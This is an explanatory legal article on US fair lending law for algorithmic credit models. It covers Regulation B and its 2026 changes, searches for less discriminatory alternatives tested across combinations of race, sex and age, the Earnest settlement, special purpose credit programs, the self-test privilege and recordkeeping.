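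Under comment 2(p)-4 of the official commentary to Regulation B, a statistically sound scoring system may use age, as long as age doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over. The comment continues: "Besides age, no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable." The lender therefore can't give Black women extra points or score them with a separate model. It also can't let the effect of age differ between men and women, since the model would then be using sex.

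If Black women with a predicted 80% chance of repaying actually repay 90% of the time, the lender has to correct the error with other information, such as rent payments.

### Using race and sex only to build the model

Many of the training methods in the previous section require data on the race and sex of past applicants but not of new ones. Whether using these methods counts as disparate treatment is disputed, and no court appears to have decided the question for a credit model.

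*Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) argues that courts are likely to see most algorithmic fairness methods as affirmative action, and that race-based adjustments to scores would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) adds that a model can treat people differently by race or sex without being given either, because it can infer them from other inputs. Its experiments used photographs, which reveal race and sex much more clearly than a credit file does. But training a model with a penalty for each Black woman it refuses still encourages it to use whatever in the file identifies Black women.

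The opposing argument, which *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* attributes to several machine-learning papers, is that a model can't be treating people differently by race if it isn't given their race when it scores them. Two applicants with identical files get identical scores. A lender also has to choose some model, and no applicant is entitled to the one that favors them.

Both sides can cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) uses the case to show that reducing one kind of discrimination can increase the other. But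 the Court accepted that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to all races while designing it. By analogy, a lender is safer comparing models before it uses any of them than reversing decisions afterwards.

The 2026 rule strengthens the case for caution, because comment 6(a)-2 bans intentional proxies meant to help a group as well as those meant to harm it. A lender that gave points for membership in a historically Black sorority to approve more Black women would violate that ban. Under comment 6(a)-1, a lender judging creditworthiness also can't consider information it was allowed to collect only for a self-test. It is unclear whether training a model counts as judging creditworthiness, but a careful lender would keep self-test answers out of its training data.

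Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about what lenders did before the rule changed. Many lenders kept protected data away from the people who built their models. Some builders couldn't see the results of the disparity tests. One engineer described teams being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another lender gave its builders a tool that estimated bias but limited how often they could run it, because someone who ran it 150 times could infer the demographic data.

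Lawyers at one firm accepted using demographic data to compare models after training. This is probably the most defensible use, because the data never shape an individual model's scores. Black and colleagues, citing the legal scholar Pauline Kim, reject the industry's view that protected data must stay out of model development altogether. They report that lenders who hold that view tend to use less effective methods.

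### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is another model or rule that serves the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that there are often many equally accurate ways to select people, some with more disparate impact than others, so a lender has good reason to expect that an alternative exists. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) makes the stronger claim that an equally accurate and less discriminatory model "almost always exists", and argues that the law should require developers to make a reasonable search for one. A lender still has to search to learn how much smaller the disparity would be.

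A search might go like this:

1. Choose a measure of performance and decide how much of it to give up, before seeing any results by group.
2. Build alternative models with different inputs and settings.
3. Discard those that perform too badly, and compare the approval rates of the rest for every group on the list.
4. Retest the best ones on applicants who played no part in the search. With thousands of candidates, some will look good by chance.
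5. Adopt one, or record why not.

Most of the lenders that Black and colleagues heard about relied on "drop-one" analysis, which removes one input at a time and retrains the model. The method works poorly for complex models, probably because they can recover the missing information from other inputs. If the invented lender removes years with the same employer, for example, the model may learn much the same information from the age of the applicant's payroll account. A few lenders built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best.

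Other lenders accepted no loss of performance. One interviewee described modelers who would reject an alternative model that scored 0.49 on a standard performance measure because the original scored 0.50. The same person asked why a lender that lets a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it can't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. The question is fair, but a lender could answer that it would prevent the slippage too if retraining were free.

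The law doesn't settle how much loss is acceptable. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) finds the alternative described variously as "equally effective", "approximately equally effective", and serving "the same purpose with less discriminatory effect". Under the strictest wording, the model that scored 0.49 wouldn't qualify as an alternative.

### When several groups must improve at once

Suppose the invented lender's search leaves three candidates that perform almost as well as its current model. Each approves the same total of 6,560 people:

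| | Current | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 64% | 66% | 64% | 65% |
| White women | 70% | 67% | 67% | 66% |
| Black men | 72% | 66% | 82% | 66% |
| Black women | 48% | 58% | 50% | 66% |
| Lowest ratio between these cells | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Ratio of applicants aged 62 or over to younger ones | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

A lender that looked only at race might choose model B, which approves 66% of Black applicants and 65.5% of white applicants. But the gap in approval rates between Black men and Black women would grow from 24 percentage points to 32. A lender that checked combinations of race and sex would choose model C and start turning away older applicants. A lender that went by the worst ratio anywhere on its list would choose model A, although Black women would still have the lowest approval rate.

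Compared with the current model, Model A approves 100 more Black women and 80 more white men, but 120 fewer white women and 60 fewer Black men. The more characteristics define the groups, the harder it is to find a model that helps one group without hurting another. Black and colleagues report that practical tools for improving outcomes for all groups at once don't yet exist. An engineer told them that lenders work with a "2 by 7 matrix" of demographic groups, and another said that testing mostly covered race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

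Even when a search finds a model with a smaller disparity, the lender's executives can keep the original. Regulation B no longer requires the lender to justify an unintended disparity, although the Fair Housing Act or state law still may.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company that used automated models. According to the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, until September 2017 one model used the average default rate at the applicant's college. The state alleged that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. It also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, and that until June 2023 the company had automatically rejected noncitizens without a green card. Earnest denied breaking the law.

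Earnest agreed to stop using college default rates and college rankings. It must test its models every year and after events such as a model update, and change them where necessary to comply with fair lending law. But the agreement doesn't expressly require Earnest to search for less discriminatory alternatives or check combinations of protected characteristics, so it could meet the written terms without calculating an approval rate for Black women. The state also made separate allegations about race and immigration status.

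The state and Earnest settled without a lawsuit. The state alleged that Earnest had broken state law against unfair and deceptive practices, partly by violating the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The 2026 rule would make that part harder to argue now. But the state also called the use of college default rates unfair in itself, and that claim doesn't depend on Regulation B. Unfairness law typically weighs the harm of a practice against its benefits, and *Algorithmic UDAP* suggests using the same comparison to decide when a less harmful model should replace an existing one.

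### Special purpose credit programs

Since 1976 the Act has let for-profit lenders limit some programs to people with "special social needs", under standards set by regulators. In 1977 the Federal Reserve Board gave a program for impoverished American Indians as an example. Under the old rules, the hypothetical lender could have limited a loan program to Black women if it showed that they would probably be refused or offered worse terms under its usual standards.

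New § 1002.8(b)(3) prohibits a for-profit lender's program from considering race, color, national origin or sex, "or any combination thereof", in deciding who is eligible. A program for Black women over 62 is therefore illegal, even though age is a permitted characteristic. The ban also covers programs that a for-profit lender merely participates in, so the lender probably can't avoid it by working with a charity. Nonprofits can still run their own programs, and programs authorized by law or ordered by a court can continue.

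The CFPB argues that any such program discriminates against the people it excludes, and that Congress meant to allow this only where people would otherwise "effectively be denied credit". It believes that 50 years of anti-discrimination law have changed credit markets, and it found no evidence of a market where people can't get credit because of their race or sex. It also cites recent Supreme Court decisions against racial preferences, though it doesn't decide whether the programs are unconstitutional.

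Critics replied that Congress had authorized the programs and that only Congress could end them. They pointed to persistent gaps in homeownership and wealth, and argued that constitutional limits on government don't apply to private lenders. Rouzer describes the programs as an important tool for overcoming the effects of past and present discrimination. Some critics also noted that the CFPB relies on committee reports to interpret "special social needs" after giving them little weight on the effects test. The CFPB answers that the phrase is vague enough to require sources beyond the statute's text, while the ban on discrimination is clear.

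The CFPB's best argument is that the Act expressly lets it set the standards for these programs. It also argues that the programs are unnecessary because the law already forbids lenders from refusing people for their race. That argument is weaker, because Congress banned race discrimination in credit and authorized the programs in the same 1976 law, so it evidently didn't think the ban would be enough.

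In June 2026 the CFPB also withdrew its 2020 guidance on designing these programs (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers*, 2026). The agency considered the guidance "now outdated", according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

### Which combinations a program can still use

For-profit lenders can still use religion, marital status, age and public-assistance income, alone or together. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) adds the use of consumer credit rights to the list. A lender could in theory offer a program to Muslims over 62, or to unmarried people on public assistance. It would need a written plan that:

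- identifies the class and sets the lending standards;
- gives evidence of the need;
- explains why the class would not get such credit under the lender's actual standards;
- explains why the program has to use these characteristics and why no program without them would work.

The lender also needs evidence for each borrower that, without the program, the borrower "would not receive such credit as a result of those specific characteristics". It is no longer enough that the borrower would receive credit on worse terms.

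Several commenters objected that no lender would put this in writing, because doing so amounts to admitting that the lender would otherwise discriminate illegally. The CFPB replied that a lender seeking an exception to the Act's central rule should have to explain why the characteristic makes credit unavailable, "including from that creditor".

The objection is strongest for religion, which a lender can never lawfully count against an applicant. Suppose a lender wants to help older Muslims who avoid paying interest. It could offer an interest-free product to everyone, so it would struggle to show that it needs a religious restriction. The objection is weaker for age and public assistance, which a lender may lawfully consider in some ways. For example, it may ask whether an 80-year-old's benefits will continue, or whether a 30-year loan with a small deposit suits that applicant. A program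 that only favors older people doesn't need the exception, because the Act already allows lenders to favor them.

The hypothetical lender's most practical option is a program open to anyone with, for example, a short work record and two years of on-time rent payments. Many Black women may qualify if local employers rarely hired them. The CFPB confirms that programs based on income or geography are legal if they are open to people of every race and sex and the criteria are not a proxy or pretext. The lender should be able to show that its criteria identify good borrowers. If its files show that it chose the criteria only to approve more Black women, it could have a problem under comment 6(a)-2.

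### What the self-test privilege protects

A lender may hesitate to look for disparities because a plaintiff could use the results against it. The Act therefore makes some self-tests privileged, so applicants and government agencies cannot obtain or use the results in a case under the Act. The 2026 rule removed the words "prospective applicant" from this provision, a change the CFPB describes as a technical correction.

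Under § 1002.15 of Regulation B, the privilege covers only self-tests that create new information the lender couldn't get from its loan files. Sending Black women and Black men with similar finances to ask about a loan would qualify, and so would surveying borrowers about their treatment, but a statistical analysis of existing applications would not. If the invented lender is a mortgage lender that found the 48% rate in its own records, the privilege doesn't cover that finding. The same is probably true if it is a car lender that estimated race and sex from names and addresses.

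If a self-test shows that a violation probably occurred, the lender keeps the privilege only if it takes appropriate corrective action. It can also lose the privilege by publishing the results or using them in its own defense. The privilege does not cover the underlying loan files or the fact that the lender ran a test. The Fair Housing Act has a similar privilege, but neither by its terms covers a case brought only under state law. Lenders often ask lawyers to direct their analyses so that attorney-client privilege may apply instead.

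### Federal limits and state duties

A lender in New Jersey can be liable under state law if its model has an unjustified disparate impact on Black women. But if it replaces the model to help them, applicants who lose out may accuse it of intentional discrimination under federal law. Under model A, for example, a white woman who would have qualified under the old model could ask for the documents that explain the change. Venable expects some lenders outside the mortgage market to cut back on testing because of this risk.

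The two sets of duties conflict less often than lenders fear. Regulation B overrides state laws that require or permit something the Act forbids, but not those that protect applicants more. New Jersey can therefore require a lender to drop an unnecessary input, but not to add points for race. If years with the same employer add little to the prediction of repayment, the lender can drop that input for that reason and comply with both laws. The decision is harder when an input predicts repayment well but also causes a large disparity, though state law may accept the lender's justification unless a good enough alternative exists.

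Stopping all tests would be a risky way to avoid the conflict. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a law firm's blog, lenders will probably put more effort into looking for disparate treatment and proxies. A lender can't check whether an input works as a proxy for being a Black woman without comparing Black women with other applicants.

### The records to keep

Before the rule changed, lenders often wrote a memo for regulators when a model had a disparate impact. One interviewee told Black and colleagues that the memo would list the model's inputs, performance and test results, and any viable alternatives, with the reasons for adopting or rejecting them. Earnest has to keep more records than this, including the data and parameters behind each model, the dates it was in use, and the inputs, prediction and outcome for every application.

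Neither list mentions combinations. A lender or auditor who wants to cover them could add entries like these:

| Record | Example for the invented lender |
|---|---|
| Groups tested | All four combinations of race and sex, then each split at age 62; race and sex as stated by applicants |
| Groups omitted, and why | All groups involving religion, because the lender has no data; separated Black women under 25, because only four applied (three approved) |
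| Uncertainty | Black women: 480 of 1,000 approved, 95% range 45% to 51% |
| Alternatives tried | Models A, B and C, with approval rates for every group, performance on new applicants and the loss the lender had agreed to accept |
| Decision | Who chose the model, when, and for what business reason |

The lender should date the list of groups and the acceptable loss in performance, to show that it set them before seeing the results. It should also keep the models it rejected, because without them nobody can check whether model A was the best available.

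Earnest must keep its records of lending decisions for four years. Other lenders would be safer keeping theirs for five, since Venable notes that people have five years to sue under the Act. Most of these records won't be privileged, so lenders should write them expecting an opponent to read them. The records should state the purpose of each change accurately and still include the group with the worst result.
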